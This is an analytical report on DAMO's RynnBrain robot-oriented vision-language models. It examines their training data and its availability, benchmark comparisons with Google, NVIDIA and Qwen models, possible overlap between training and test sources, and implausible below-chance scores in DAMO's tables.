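Li and colleagues kept most of this mixture for RynnBrain 1.1, but they list the sources without a count for each group. Their largest additions support the new 3D boxes and contact points.

The 3D boxes come from two sources. WildDet3D has about a million images of objects in some 12,000 categories, but software estimated most of its boxes from 2D images, so many contain errors. People checked the boxes in only about 103,000 images. FoundationPose has 1.85 million computer-generated images with exact boxes, but they show only 928 different objects. DAMO combined the two so that the model could learn about many kinds of objects from WildDet3D and learn accurate distances and angles from FoundationPose.

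For contact points, DAMO assembled 2.6 million samples from five grasping datasets. Much of this data was simulated grasps without a usable picture, so DAMO created the pictures. Its software kept only camera views that showed the whole object and made the grasp's position and angle clear, because a model can't learn to predict a grasp from a picture that doesn't show the relevant part of the object.

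Another set of robot recordings, Galaxea-G0, was added to the planning data. It had labels for the sub-tasks but no overall requests, so Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the requests from the lists of sub-tasks. These requests describe what the robot went on to do, so they may be more precise than what a person would say to a robot at home.

### Which data are available

DAMO does not seem to have published the training data it made itself. Dang and colleagues do not list training data among their releases, and the RynnBrain-8B model card provides none. In late July 2026, the Hugging Face page for the RynnBrain 1.1 report by Li and colleagues still had no linked dataset.

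Most of the training samples come from other groups' datasets, which are available to anyone who wants to repeat the training. The unavailable data include DAMO's home videos and the questions based on them, the hand-marked points and paths, and RynnBrain-Planning. For the scene-text data, the original videos are public but DAMO's annotations are not. RynnBrain-Bench can't replace the missing data, because a model trained on it could no longer be fairly tested with it.

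The training software is easier to obtain. The model card for RynnBrain 1.1-9B refers developers to RynnScale, DAMO's training system, for details of pretraining. Alibaba Cloud calls it "proprietary", whereas Dang and colleagues say they released their training framework as open source. Alibaba Cloud may mean only that DAMO developed it.

Outside researchers could rebuild much of the data with their own home videos, annotators, GPT-5.2 or a similar model, and a replacement for the in-house model that divided tasks into steps. The dataset would be similar but not identical, so any difference in the finished model's scores could come from the videos, the annotators or the replacement models. Training Qwen3-VL on the public portion alone would be cheaper and would give some idea of how much DAMO's own data contributed.

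Even the exact proportions are uncertain, because the text of the February report and its summary table give different figures. The affordance samples described in the text add up to about 740,000, but the table lists 1.13 million. For grasps, the text gives 1.3 million and the table 1.00 million. DAMO may have used some samples more than once and left others out. The report's table of training settings includes the learning rates and batch sizes, but not the number of passes through the data.

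## Scores on public benchmarks against Google, NVIDIA and others

At the launch, DAMO claimed records on 16 open benchmarks, but it does not seem to have published a list of them. The Huanqiu report names only the kinds of test, and Zhang is no more specific. Of the 20 embodied benchmarks in the technical report, six belong to DAMO's own RynnBrain-Bench and 14 come from other groups. The 16 must therefore include some of DAMO's own tests or some that are not in the technical report.

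Whether a score is a record also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Dang and colleagues compare RynnBrain-2B and RynnBrain-8B with open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They compare RynnBrain-30B-A3B with larger open models and with commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Counting the best score in each row of their two tables gives very different results:

| Result | RynnBrain-2B or 8B against small models | RynnBrain-30B against large and commercial models |
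|---|---|---|
| Best score | 17 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Tied for best | 1 | 1 |
| Behind another model | 2 | 10 |
| Best score on the 14 outside tests | 11 | 5 |

RynnBrain came first among models of similar size often enough to make a claim of 16 first places believable. With commercial models included, it came first on fewer than half of the tests. Liu's more cautious English wording fits these tables better than the Chinese claim does.

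DAMO also claimed that the 30B model outperformed 72-billion-parameter models. The only model of that size in the tables is Pelican-VL-72B, another open model for robots. RynnBrain-30B beats it on 19 of the 20 embodied tests and four of the eight general vision tests. That is a good result for a model with 3 billion active parameters, although DAMO ran most of the Pelican-VL tests itself. None of these tests measures how fast or smoothly a robot moves, which DAMO said the model's smaller size would improve.

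### What the tests ask

**VSI-Bench** tests whether a model understands the layout of a room from a video. It has to count objects, estimate sizes and distances, and work out directions and routes. A typical question asks for the distance in metres between the sofa and the stove, measured between their closest points. Some questions are multiple-choice. For those that need a number, the score is the mean relative accuracy (MRA):

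MRA = (1/10) × Σ [ |ŷ − y| ÷ y < 1 − θ ], for θ = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95

Here y is the correct number, ŷ is the model's answer, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. The formula compares the error with ten limits, from 50 per cent down to 5 per cent, and the answer gets a tenth of a point for each limit it stays within. If the correct distance is 3.5 metres and the model answers 3.0, the error is about 14 per cent, which is within eight of the limits, so the score is 0.8. An answer of 1.5 metres is off by 57 per cent and scores 0.

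**RoboSpatial** has two kinds of question about indoor pictures. Some need a yes or no, for example on whether one object is to the left of another, and others require the model to mark a place. *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026), a paper on a different system, reproduces a question of the second kind, in which the model must mark several points in the empty space in front of a bathtub. The reference answer is four points on a scale from 0 to 1, which enclose an area near the bottom of the picture, from about 43 to 69 per cent of its width. On RynnBrain's scale from 0 to 1000, the point (550, 900) would be inside that area.

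**ERQA** (Embodied Reasoning Question Answering) comes from Google's robotics team. It has 400 multiple-choice questions, each worth a quarter of a percentage point, on topics that include spatial reasoning, movement paths, choosing an action, and combining several views.

**MindCube** tests whether a model can combine a few photographs of one scene taken from different positions. The questions are about things that no single photograph shows, such as what is behind the camera in the second picture. **MMSI** also requires reasoning across several images.

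**RefSpatial-Bench** tests whether a model can point to the correct place when a description combines several spatial relations. An instruction might ask for the free space between a plate and the second cup from the left. The model has to count the cups to find the correct one, then mark a spot between it and the plate.

### The comparison with NVIDIA

RynnBrain-8B scored higher than NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2-8B on 19 of the 20 embodied tests. The scores were 71.0 to 53.7 on VSI-Bench, 56.6 to 43.9 on MindCube and 59.2 to 33.1 on RefSpatial-Bench. RynnBrain-8B also scored higher on six of the eight general vision tests.

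Four of the 19 leads are tiny. The lead on ERQA is 46.8 to 46.0, or three questions. The others are 14.1 to 13.7 on the grasping test VMRD-Grasp, 64.5 to 64.0 on one of DAMO's own tests, and an error of 0.35 against 0.36 in predicting paths on ShareRobot-Trajectory. A different prompt could reverse any of them.

NVIDIA's model beat RynnBrain on QAEgo4D, 46.9 to 43.9, even though RynnBrain had trained on data from QAEgo4D. The benchmark tests recall of earlier events in a long first-person video, such as where the camera wearer left an object. This ability is close to the spatiotemporal memory that DAMO advertised.

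In DAMO's tables, an asterisk marks a score that DAMO obtained by running another company's model. All 14 scores for NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2-8B on the outside tests have one. DAMO must also have run the model on its own six tests, so the embodied comparison contains no figure from NVIDIA. NVIDIA may not have published scores for these tests, since Cosmos-Reason2 was less than two months old at RynnBrain's launch. But DAMO had to choose the prompts and video frames and decide how to read the answers. It knew how to get the best results from its own model and had less reason to do so for NVIDIA's.

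The choice of answer format matters most in pointing tests. Li and colleagues give separate scores for the two halves of RoboSpatial:

| Model | Yes-or-no questions | Pointing |
|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-8B | 80.0 | 60.1 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 76.3 | 24.6 |
| RynnBrain-2B | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 65.3 | 11.5 |

Comparing the two 2B models is especially informative because they share a base model. They perform about equally at judging whether a spatial relation holds, but very differently at marking a place. DAMO's localisation training could easily explain such a gap, though a mismatch in answer format could also cause part of it. Google's Gemini models, for example, normally write the vertical coordinate before the horizontal one. If software read their answer to the bathtub question in the opposite order, it would turn the correct point (550, 900) into (900, 550), which is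 outside the marked area and would score zero.

The answer format almost certainly explains other models' very low scores on the grasping tests. On Cornell-Grasp, where the answer is a rotated rectangle for the gripper, the 7B versions of RoboBrain 2.0 and Pelican-VL both score 0.0 and Xiaomi's MiMo-Embodied-7B scores 0.2. These models had probably never learned to write such rectangles, whereas RynnBrain's training data included about a million examples. RynnBrain-8B ranks first on both Cornell-Grasp and VMRD-Grasp, but its own scores are also low, at 26.6 and 14.1, and the rankings are weak evidence that it is better at choosing where to hold an object.

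### The comparison with Google

According to the launch claim, RynnBrain had surpassed Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but the February tables do not include that model. DAMO did not publish scores for it until July, in the report on RynnBrain 1.1. The next table shows those scores beside the February ones. It also includes Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose Google model that was in the February tables. An asterisk again marks a score that DAMO obtained by running a Google model itself.

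| Test | RynnBrain-8B | RynnBrain-30B | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 71.0 | 74.5 | 45.8 | 48.8* |
| RoboSpatial | 73.1 | 70.0 | 62.6 | 56.0* |
| MindCube | 56.6 | 63.4 | 54.7 | 70.8 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 59.2 | 59.2 | 48.5 | 65.5 |
| ERQA | 46.8 | 46.3 | 54.8 | 70.5 |
| MMSI | 39.6 | 39.5 | not given | 49.2 |

RynnBrain-30B beats Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on four of the five tests for which both have scores, including VSI-Bench, where it leads by almost 29 points. The smaller RynnBrain-8B wins on the same four. The claim that RynnBrain outperforms Google's model therefore has reasonable support on these tests, though RynnBrain came out five months later.

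Google's model beats RynnBrain-30B on ERQA by 8.5 points, or 34 questions. Google wrote ERQA, so its developers would have known well what such questions require, and the test may favor Google just as some other tests may favor DAMO. But Google's authorship is not the whole explanation, since Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scores far above RynnBrain-30B on ERQA, with 60.0 in DAMO's February table.

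RoboSpatial again has two very different halves. On the yes-or-no questions, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scores 79.3, close to RynnBrain-8B's 80.0, but on pointing it scores 31.1 against RynnBrain-8B's 60.1. Gemini's scores in the July table have no asterisk, so DAMO presumably took them from an earlier publication. The low pointing score is odd because Google presents the model as good at pointing, and the test would be worth repeating with Google's recommended prompt.

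Google reports a combined score for 15 benchmarks, which can't be compared with separate results on five or six. The comparison with Google is also out of date because neither of DAMO's reports includes the newer Gemini Robotics ER 2.

Gemini 3 Pro was the stronger competitor in February. It beat RynnBrain-30B on ERQA, MMSI, MindCube, RefSpatial-Bench and EgoTextVQA. On EgoTextVQA, which has questions about text in first-person videos, it scored 45.5 against 34.6, even though DAMO trained RynnBrain on extensive data for reading text. RynnBrain-30B won on eight of the 14 outside tests, including VSI-Bench, RoboSpatial and EgoTaskQA, which covers everyday activities.

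Of Gemini 3 Pro's 14 scores on outside benchmarks, ten have an asterisk, which means DAMO ran the test itself. RynnBrain wins on eight of those ten, while Gemini wins on all four of the others. This doesn't prove that DAMO tested Gemini badly, because companies tend to publish scores for tests on which their models do well, and several of the ten are specialised robotics tests that suit RynnBrain. Still, an independent run of Gemini 3 Pro on VSI-Bench and RoboSpatial would be more convincing than DAMO's own.

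On the eight general vision tests, RynnBrain-30B beats Gemini 3 Pro only on DocVQA (questions about scanned documents) and ties with it on InfoVQA (questions about infographics). It trails by almost 17 points on VideoMME, a general video test.

### Training data from the same sources as the tests

Several of the benchmarks come from the same projects as RynnBrain's training data. EgoTaskQA and QAEgo4D each supplied both training data and a test. The Open-X VQA test comes from the Robo2VLM paper, whose dataset is also in the training mixture. RefSpatial-Bench and the two ShareRobot tests likewise come from the projects that produced the RefSpatial and ShareRobot training data. Several of VSI-Bench's creators also created VSI-590K, a large set of training questions of similar types.

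Datasets like these usually have separate training and test portions, and DAMO may well have used only the training portions. Dang and colleagues describe filtering the training data for quality, length and repetition, but they do not describe checking for videos or questions that also appear in a test. Li and colleagues describe no such check for RynnBrain 1.1 either. There is no direct evidence that RynnBrain saw any test answers during training.

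Even with a clean separation between training and test data, this kind of training gives a model an advantage. The test may use videos from the same sort of home, filmed with the same equipment, and its questions may follow the same templates. The model also learns the annotators' conventions. If a dataset's annotators always record the path of the robot's gripper, a model that marks the path of the carried object will score lower, even though both paths could be sensible answers to an instruction to move a cup. On distance questions, a model trained on similar scans will have learned roughly how far a sofa usually is from a stove, which helps when the video is unclear.

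DAMO's own spatial questions, such as the one about the door and the telephone, also have much the same form as VSI-Bench's distance questions.

The scores give a rough test of how much this matters. The table below groups 11 of the outside benchmarks by whether the mixture includes a dataset from the same source. It leaves out the two grasping tests, because their answer format is unusual, and ShareRobot-Trajectory, which uses a different scale. A positive number means RynnBrain is ahead.

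| Test | Related training data | RynnBrain-8B against Cosmos-Reason2-8B | RynnBrain-30B against Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | VSI-590K | +17.3 | +25.7 |
| EgoTaskQA | EgoTaskQA | +16.8 | +10.5 |
| Open-X VQA | Robo2VLM | +19.0 | +27.4 |
| QAEgo4D | QAEgo4D | −3.0 | +5.2 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | RefSpatial | +26.1 | −6.3 |
| ShareRobot-Affordance | ShareRobot | +7.6 | +16.3 |
| **Average of these six** | | **+14.0** | **+13.1** |
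| MMSI | none listed | +8.3 | −9.7 |
| ERQA | none listed | +0.8 | −24.2 |
| RoboSpatial | none listed | +14.1 | +14.0 |
| EgoTextVQA | none listed | +5.1 | −10.9 |
| MindCube | none listed | +12.7 | −7.4 |
| **Average of these five** | | **+8.2** | **−7.6** |

RynnBrain still leads NVIDIA's model by about eight points on the tests without a related dataset, which is the better estimate of its advantage on unfamiliar material. It is 13 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro in the first group of tests and almost eight behind in the second.

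Familiarity is not the only possible explanation, because the groups differ in other ways. ERQA and MMSI need more general reasoning, which favours a large commercial model regardless of the training data. The division is also imperfect. For example, DAMO used ShareRobot for questions about robot tasks but does not list it among its affordance data. RynnBrain-8B also scored lower than NVIDIA's model on QAEgo4D, so training on related data does not guarantee a win.

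Many of RynnBrain's training videos show ordinary homes, so its VSI-Bench score may be a fair guide to how it would perform in a flat. The score is a less reliable guide for workplaces that don't resemble the training videos, such as a hospital ward or a ship's engine room.

### RynnBrain 1.1 and its rivals in mid-2026

The largest July model, RynnBrain 1.1-122B-A10B, improved on most of these scores. The table compares it with Gemini 3 Pro, Tencent's HY-Embodied 0.5 and NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Super, using the figures from Li and colleagues:

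| Test | RynnBrain 1.1-122B | Gemini 3 Pro | HY-Embodied 0.5 | Cosmos 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 75.0 | 48.8* | 68.3 | 60.9 |
| MMSI | 52.0 | 49.2 | 39.2 | 41.8 |
| MindCube | 89.6 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 40.2* |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 79.1 | 65.5 | 57.2 | 57.0 |
| ERQA | 54.3 | 70.5 | 62.3 | 51.2 |
| RoboSpatial | 70.3 | 53.0* | not given | 56.7* |

Li and colleagues say that the model outscores every open and commercial model they tested on VSI-Bench, MMSI and RefSpatial-Bench, and their tables support this. The MMSI result matters most for DAMO's case because it reverses the February loss to Gemini 3 Pro, and the training mixture contains no dataset related to that test. However, the lead is less than three points.

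RynnBrain is still weak on ERQA. The 122B model scores eight points higher than RynnBrain-30B, but 16 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro and about half a point lower than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. On RoboSpatial, it scores 70.3, slightly lower than both RynnBrain-8B and RoboBrain 2.0-32B, an older model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) that scores 72.4.

Some much smaller models score close to RynnBrain 1.1-122B or above it on individual benchmarks. Molmo2-ER, with 5 billion parameters, scores 74.5 on VSI-Bench, half a point behind RynnBrain, which is more than twenty times its size. SenseNova-SI1.5-8B beats RynnBrain on MindCube with 92.1, but scores only 8.6 on RefSpatial-Bench. Models with the right training data can evidently do very well on one of these tests without being good at the others, so developers should compare several scores before choosing a model.

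The July tables also contain some results that can hardly be right. In DAMO's run, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scores 10.4 on MindCube, below what random guessing would give. The older GPT-5.2 has 61.7 in the February table, without an asterisk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 21.0 in DAMO's run, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 58.3 in February. Two companies' models are unlikely to have both lost most of this ability within one generation. More probably, the scoring software failed to read many of the answers, or the prompt did not suit the newer models. RynnBrain 1.1-122B would still comfortably beat the older models' scores, but DAMO's comparisons with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MindCube are best ignored.

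A claim to be the best also goes out of date quickly or turns out to depend on which models were compared. *RynnUnify* (2026), an October paper on a newer model, reports an average of 57.9 on ten measures of embodied understanding, ahead of 53.2 for NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano. It describes the new model's 60.3 on RefSpatial-Bench as the best result among the models compared, although RynnBrain 1.1-9B had already scored 67.2 on that benchmark in July.

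### Tests by other groups

By autumn 2026, other research groups routinely included RynnBrain in their comparisons. *AIRIS* (2026), a benchmark of social understanding in first-person video, includes RynnBrain-30B-A3B and the two smaller RynnBrain 1.1 models. Such comparisons are useful because the testers have no stake in RynnBrain. But many testers are presenting their own models, and they often copy some of their figures from earlier reports.

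*Anvil* (2026) compares models for spatial reasoning on seven public tests:

| Test | RynnBrain-8B | RoboBrain 2.5-8B | MiMo-Embodied-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 87.87 | 94.58 | 88.82 |
| EmbSpatial | 79.78 | 75.58 | 76.24 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 59.20 | 60.50 | 48.00 |
| Where2Place | 67.00 | 68.00 | 63.60 |
| BLINK depth | 90.32 | 84.68 | 62.10 |
| ERQA | 46.80 | 45.99 | 46.75 |
| VABench-Point | 11.67 | 42.00 | 46.93 |
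| **Average** | **63.23** | **67.33** | **61.78** |

RynnBrain-8B comes second here, behind BAAI's newer RoboBrain 2.5. RynnBrain's scores on RefSpatial-Bench and ERQA match DAMO's and have a mark that figures DAMO did not publish lack, so they were probably copied from DAMO. Its score on EmbSpatial, a test of directions and distances, has no such mark and is within a point of the 80.4 that DAMO reports, which is a small but useful confirmation of DAMO's figure.

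RynnBrain-8B averages below RoboBrain 2.5 because of its very low score on VABench-Point, a test in which the model must mark the place that matters for a robot's instruction. Without that test, RynnBrain-8B would average 71.8 and RoboBrain 2.5 71.6. The low score could come from a misunderstanding about format, but RynnBrain-8B scores 67 on Where2Place, which also requires pointing, so it could evidently produce readable points for at least one such test.

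RynnBrain-8B scores 55.98 on the Anvil team's own benchmark, compared with 61.17 for RoboBrain 2.5, 45.94 for RoboBrain 2.0-7B and 4.37 for MiMo-Embodied-7B. This benchmark is a better check than the public tests because it appeared eight months after RynnBrain, so DAMO could hardly have prepared for it. The result suggests that much of RynnBrain's spatial ability carries over to new questions.

*ME-Brain-1.0* (2026), which tests the July model, also reports a weakness on VABench-Point. RynnBrain 1.1-9B scores 20.3 there, compared with 67.0 for the ME-Brain team's own 4B model. Its overall average is 62.1, just below the 62.7 of PhysBrain 1.5-8B and well below the 70.9 of the ME-Brain team's largest model. RynnBrain still scores highest of the six models on four of the tests, including MMSI and RefSpatial-Bench. Its scores on those two tests, and on ERQA, MindCube, EmbSpatial and RoboSpatial,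 are identical to DAMO's, so the evaluation is only partly independent.

Scores for the same model on the same test can vary between testers. *Anvil* and *ME-Brain-1.0* both give MiMo-Embodied-7B about 88.8 on CV-Bench and 48.0 on RefSpatial-Bench, but on VABench-Point *Anvil* reports 46.93 and *ME-Brain-1.0* reports 33.3. That difference of almost 14 points is larger than many of the leads in DAMO's tables.

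One reason scores differ is that testers measure success differently. On the web page for *PhysBrain 1.5*, another robot model, DeepCybo warns that published results may use inconsistent metrics. It therefore reran all the models in its comparison, using each model's official prompt and answer format where available. For ten tests of pointing and locating, it used the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's points that are correct with the share of the targets that it found. Suppose a model is told to mark all four cups in a picture and marks only one cup, correctly. A metric that checks only whether its points are correct gives it 100 per cent. But it found only a quarter of the cups, so its F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.25 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.4.

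RynnBrain's worst results are on *EPIC-Bench*, a benchmark from May 2026. It tests how precisely models can locate things that matter to a robot, such as a described object, a path it could take, or a place to put something down. The full results cover 82 model variants. RynnBrain-8B averages 22.34, compared with 37.16 for MiMo-Embodied-7B. Even Qwen3-VL-4B, an ordinary VLM half the size of RynnBrain-8B, gets 33.24.

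| Category | RynnBrain-8B | RynnBrain-Plan-8B | MiMo-Embodied-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects described by basic attributes | 28.31 | 23.53 | 41.22 |
| Ground detection | 7.98 | 2.12 | 24.67 |
| Feasible path | 5.95 | 19.57 | 32.22 |
| Affordance region | 0.13 | 0.11 | 8.71 |
| Placement region | 11.26 | 31.02 | 33.88 |

These numbers are hard to reconcile with DAMO's, since RynnBrain trained most on locating objects and areas. The score of 0.13 for affordance regions is especially strange. The answer format may explain much of that failure, because RynnBrain learned to mark an affordance with a single point, which covers almost none of a region.

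RynnBrain-Plan-8B is RynnBrain-8B with further training on a few hundred planning examples, yet its score for placement regions is almost three times as high. So little training is unlikely to have taught it much about where things fit on a table. It may instead have changed how the model responds to instructions, in which case RynnBrain-8B already had some of the ability but did not show it under these test conditions. The other scores don't all fit this explanation, because RynnBrain-Plan-8B is worse than RynnBrain-8B at finding the ground and at finding objects from basic attributes.

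Developers can't assume that RynnBrain's high scores will hold if a request is worded differently or requires a different kind of answer. If a robot's software requests regions but the model was trained to give points, the robot may fail at tasks that RynnBrain does well in DAMO's tests.

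## Gains over the Qwen base models, and the effect of size

RynnBrain-8B has the same design as Qwen3-VL-8B and started from its weights, so any difference in their scores should come from DAMO's further training, unless the testers ran the two models differently. Score differences between RynnBrain and rival robot models are harder to explain, because those models differ from it in almost everything, including their design, their original training and the data their developers added later.

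The comparison can't separate the effects of the new data, the practice with DAMO's answer format and the loss that favours short answers, because RynnBrain's training combined all three. DAMO also compared its models with Qwen-based ones in simulated navigation and robot control, and reported gains in both.

### What the added training changed

Dang and colleagues give these scores for the nine cognition tests that come from other groups. The last column shows the change for the 30B model compared with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B:

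| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | RynnBrain-8B | Change | Change at 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindCube | 36.0 | 56.6 | +20.6 | +24.4 |
| RoboSpatial | 58.2 | 73.1 | +14.9 | +14.6 |
| EgoTaskQA | 57.8 | 72.5 | +14.7 | +14.7 |
| Open-X VQA | 59.8 | 74.0 | +14.2 | +6.6 |
| VSI-Bench | 60.3 | 71.0 | +10.7 | +8.7 |
| MMSI | 29.6 | 39.6 | +10.0 | +18.4 |
| ERQA | 44.8 | 46.8 | +2.0 | +3.3 |
| QAEgo4D | 44.0 | 43.9 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
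| EgoTextVQA | 38.9 | 31.6 | −7.3 | −6.7 |

RynnBrain-8B also gains 25 to 29 points on DAMO's own two cognition tests, so it beats its base model on 9 of the 11 cognition tests. It also beats it on all nine localisation tests, though only very slightly on two path-prediction tests.

RynnBrain-8B gains an average of 8.8 points over its Qwen base model on the six outside tests whose creators also supplied training data, and 8.0 points on the five whose creators did not. The gap between the two groups was much wider in the comparisons with Google's and NVIDIA's models, so the comparison with Qwen is better evidence that DAMO's training taught the model something general about space.

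Outside results support the MMSI gain. *S-Agent 2.0* (Gong, Wang et al., 2026), a paper on a different spatial reasoning system, reports a score of 31.1 for Qwen3-VL-8B, close to DAMO's 29.6. It also reports 38.1 for a model that another group, SenseNova, made from the same base with its own spatial training. RynnBrain scores only slightly higher, at 39.6. DAMO's training mixture includes 800,000 public SenseNova samples, so anyone could probably get much of this gain without DAMO's private data.

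Gains of this size on MMSI are fairly new. *MMSI-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, compared three base models with versions that had extra spatial training. The changes in score ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 1.2. Yang and colleagues suspected that the training questions followed too few templates to help with the test's varied questions.

The two tests without a gain matter for a robot. On QAEgo4D, which tests recall of earlier events, RynnBrain scores practically the same as Qwen3-VL at both sizes. This suggests that its training did not improve the memory for events it inherited from Qwen3-VL.

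RynnBrain clearly does worse than Qwen3-VL, its base model, on EgoTextVQA, despite the text-reading data that DAMO added. DAMO ran the base model on this test and had no reason to inflate its score. The training clips were short and most of the questions followed templates, so RynnBrain may have learned a style of answer that the test's scoring doesn't reward. It may also read text less well in longer videos. A robot that has to find the right medicine by its label might do better with the base model.

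### How much general ability remains

Dang and colleagues state that RynnBrain maintains the general visual understanding of its base model. They tested this on five sets of questions about images and three about videos:

| Test | Material | Qwen3-VL-8B | RynnBrain-8B | Change | Change at 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | Science diagrams | 85.7 | 86.3 | +0.6 | +2.0 |
| ChartQA | Charts | 89.6 | 86.5 | −3.1 | +4.6 |
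| DocVQA | Scanned documents | 96.4 | 96.2 | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| InfoVQA | Infographics | 83.1 | 83.4 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| RealWorldQA | Everyday scenes | 71.5 | 67.3 | −4.2 | −4.0 |
| MVBench | Short videos | 68.7 | 69.5 | +0.8 | −1.5 |
| EgoSchema | First-person videos | 69.7 | 69.7 | 0.0 | −3.9 |
| VideoMME | Videos of many kinds | 71.4 | 70.7 | −0.7 | −2.6 |

The 8B model scores higher on three tests, lower on four and the same on one, and its average falls by 0.8 points. That is a small drop for a model trained on almost 20 million new samples, so the statement is roughly right.

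It is less accurate for the 30B model, which gets worse on all three video tests. Its average falls by only 0.4 points, partly because a large gain on ChartQA offsets losses on other tests. That gain is measured against DAMO's own run of Qwen3-VL-30B, which scored 83.7, six points below the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. The base model may well be better at charts than DAMO measured.

The RealWorldQA score falls by about four points at both sizes, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Of the five image tests, RealWorldQA is also the closest to what a robot's camera shows. All eight tests involve pictures or video, so they don't measure whether RynnBrain kept Qwen's ability to do mathematics, write programs or follow long written instructions.

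### Size in the February family

Increasing RynnBrain's size helps much more on some tasks than on others. From 2B to 8B, the score rises by 12.2 points on InfoVQA and 8.3 on ChartQA, which test reading infographics and charts, but by only 0.5 on VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning. DAMO's spatial training seems to have worked almost as well on the 2B model as on the 8B.

From 8B to 30B, the MindCube score rises by another 6.8 points, but the RoboSpatial score falls by 3.1 and the MMSI and ERQA scores hardly change. The 30B model has only about 3 billion active parameters, so it uses less compute per token than the 8B model, which may limit its advantage.

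### The scaling study of July 2026

For RynnBrain 1.1, Li and colleagues made size a subject of its own. They compared their 2B, 9B and 122B-A10B models with the Qwen3.5 models of the same sizes, and sorted the tests into three groups:

- **General embodied cognition:** recognising objects and understanding a scene. Both families improve with size, and Qwen3.5 gradually catches up.
- **Reasoning-intensive cognition:** combining several views and following events over time. RynnBrain 1.1 improves by 38.6 per cent from the smallest model to the largest, while Qwen3.5 gets 39.2 per cent worse.
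- **Embodied localisation:** marking objects, areas and paths. Both families improve, but the largest Qwen3.5 model stays behind the smallest RynnBrain 1.1.

From the second result, Li and colleagues conclude that multi-view reasoning requires explicit embodied training and does not emerge from general training at a larger scale. They suggest that larger models have stronger language priors, which override the visual input and make their answers more confident but less accurate.

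Their percentages match the average of just two tests, MMSI and MindCube:

| Score | 2B | 9B | 122B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain 1.1 on MMSI | 40.5 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| RynnBrain 1.1 on MindCube | 61.7 | 86.9 | 89.6 |
| **RynnBrain 1.1, average** | **51.1** | **67.0** | **70.8** |
| Qwen3.5 on MMSI | 28.3 | 13.4 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.5 on MindCube | 37.5 | 33.1 | 30.8 |
| **Qwen3.5, average** | **32.9** | **23.3** | **20.0** |

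Both tests use sets of still images, so the group doesn't really test whether a model can follow events in a video. On VSI-Bench, which uses video, Qwen3.5 improves from 44.1 to 61.0 and 66.6. Adding VSI-Bench to the group would shrink Qwen3.5's decline from 39 per cent to 3 per cent.

### Why the MMSI scores can't be right

MMSI has 1,000 questions, each with four options and one correct answer, so random guessing gives 25 per cent. Yang and colleagues confirm this figure, and the weakest of the 37 models they tested scored 24.0 per cent.

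A model that guessed would get about 250 of the 1,000 answers right, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 14. Qwen3.5-9B's score of 13.4 means it got 134 right, more than eight standard deviations below the average for guessing. The 122B model got 92 right, more than eleven standard deviations below. Weak reasoning can lower a model's score to about the level of guessing, but it can't explain scores this far below it.

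A model misled by expectations from language could in principle score below chance, because the question writers chose plausible wrong options. Yang and colleagues tested almost exactly this case by giving GPT-4o the questions without the images, and it still scored between 22 and 23.

More likely, the scoring software failed to find many of the answers and counted them as wrong. Gong and colleagues report 36.5 for Qwen3.5-9B, almost three times DAMO's figure. If that is its true accuracy, finding only about 37 per cent of the answers would produce DAMO's score.

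The models' default settings may explain why the problem grows with size. According to Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-27B, the Qwen3.5 models normally write out their reasoning before they answer. The 2B model, however, answers directly by default. Yang and colleagues limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, whereas the sample code on Qwen's card allows 81,920. If DAMO kept the short limit, the larger models could often have hit it before answering. Li and colleagues do not describe the settings they used for Qwen3.5, so this is a guess.

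The same fault may explain GPT-5.4's implausibly low MindCube score in DAMO's July table. DAMO's February figure of 21.1 for Qwen3-VL-30B on MMSI is also below chance, which makes RynnBrain-30B's gain of 18.4 points doubtful. Gong and colleagues report 29.4 for the reasoning version of that Qwen model, which would reduce the gain to about ten points, the same as for the 8B model.

Qwen3.5's smaller decline on MindCube could be real. *SpatialMind* (2026), a paper on another method for spatial reasoning, reports scores of 48.7 for Qwen3.5-4B and 43.3 for Qwen3.5-9B. Most of that drop comes from one of the test's three question types. But both scores are well above the 33.1 that DAMO reports for the 9B model.

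### Qwen's own scores

Qwen's model cards have no results for MMSI or MindCube, but they do cover three other tests in DAMO's tables. The figures for the 122B model come from the card for Qwen3.5-27B, and those for the 2B model from Qwen's card for that model. Mirai, which distributes a compressed version of Qwen3.5-9B, reproduces the 9B figures. Where Qwen gives two numbers, the first appears to be with written reasoning and the second without:

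| Test and size | Qwen3.5 according to DAMO | Qwen3.5 according to Qwen | RynnBrain 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERQA, 2B | 33.0 | 43.8 / 33.0 | 42.3 |
| ERQA, 9B | 41.5 | 55.5 | 47.5 |
| ERQA, 122B | 62.0 | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| EmbSpatial, 2B | 67.7 | 77.9 / 66.4 | 73.9 |
| EmbSpatial, 9B | 83.0 | 83.0 | 81.9 |
| EmbSpatial, 122B | 80.5 | 83.9 | 83.7 |
| RefSpatial-Bench, 2B | 30.0 | 32.9 / 30.0 | 58.5 |
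| RefSpatial-Bench, 9B | 37.3 | 58.5 | 67.2 |
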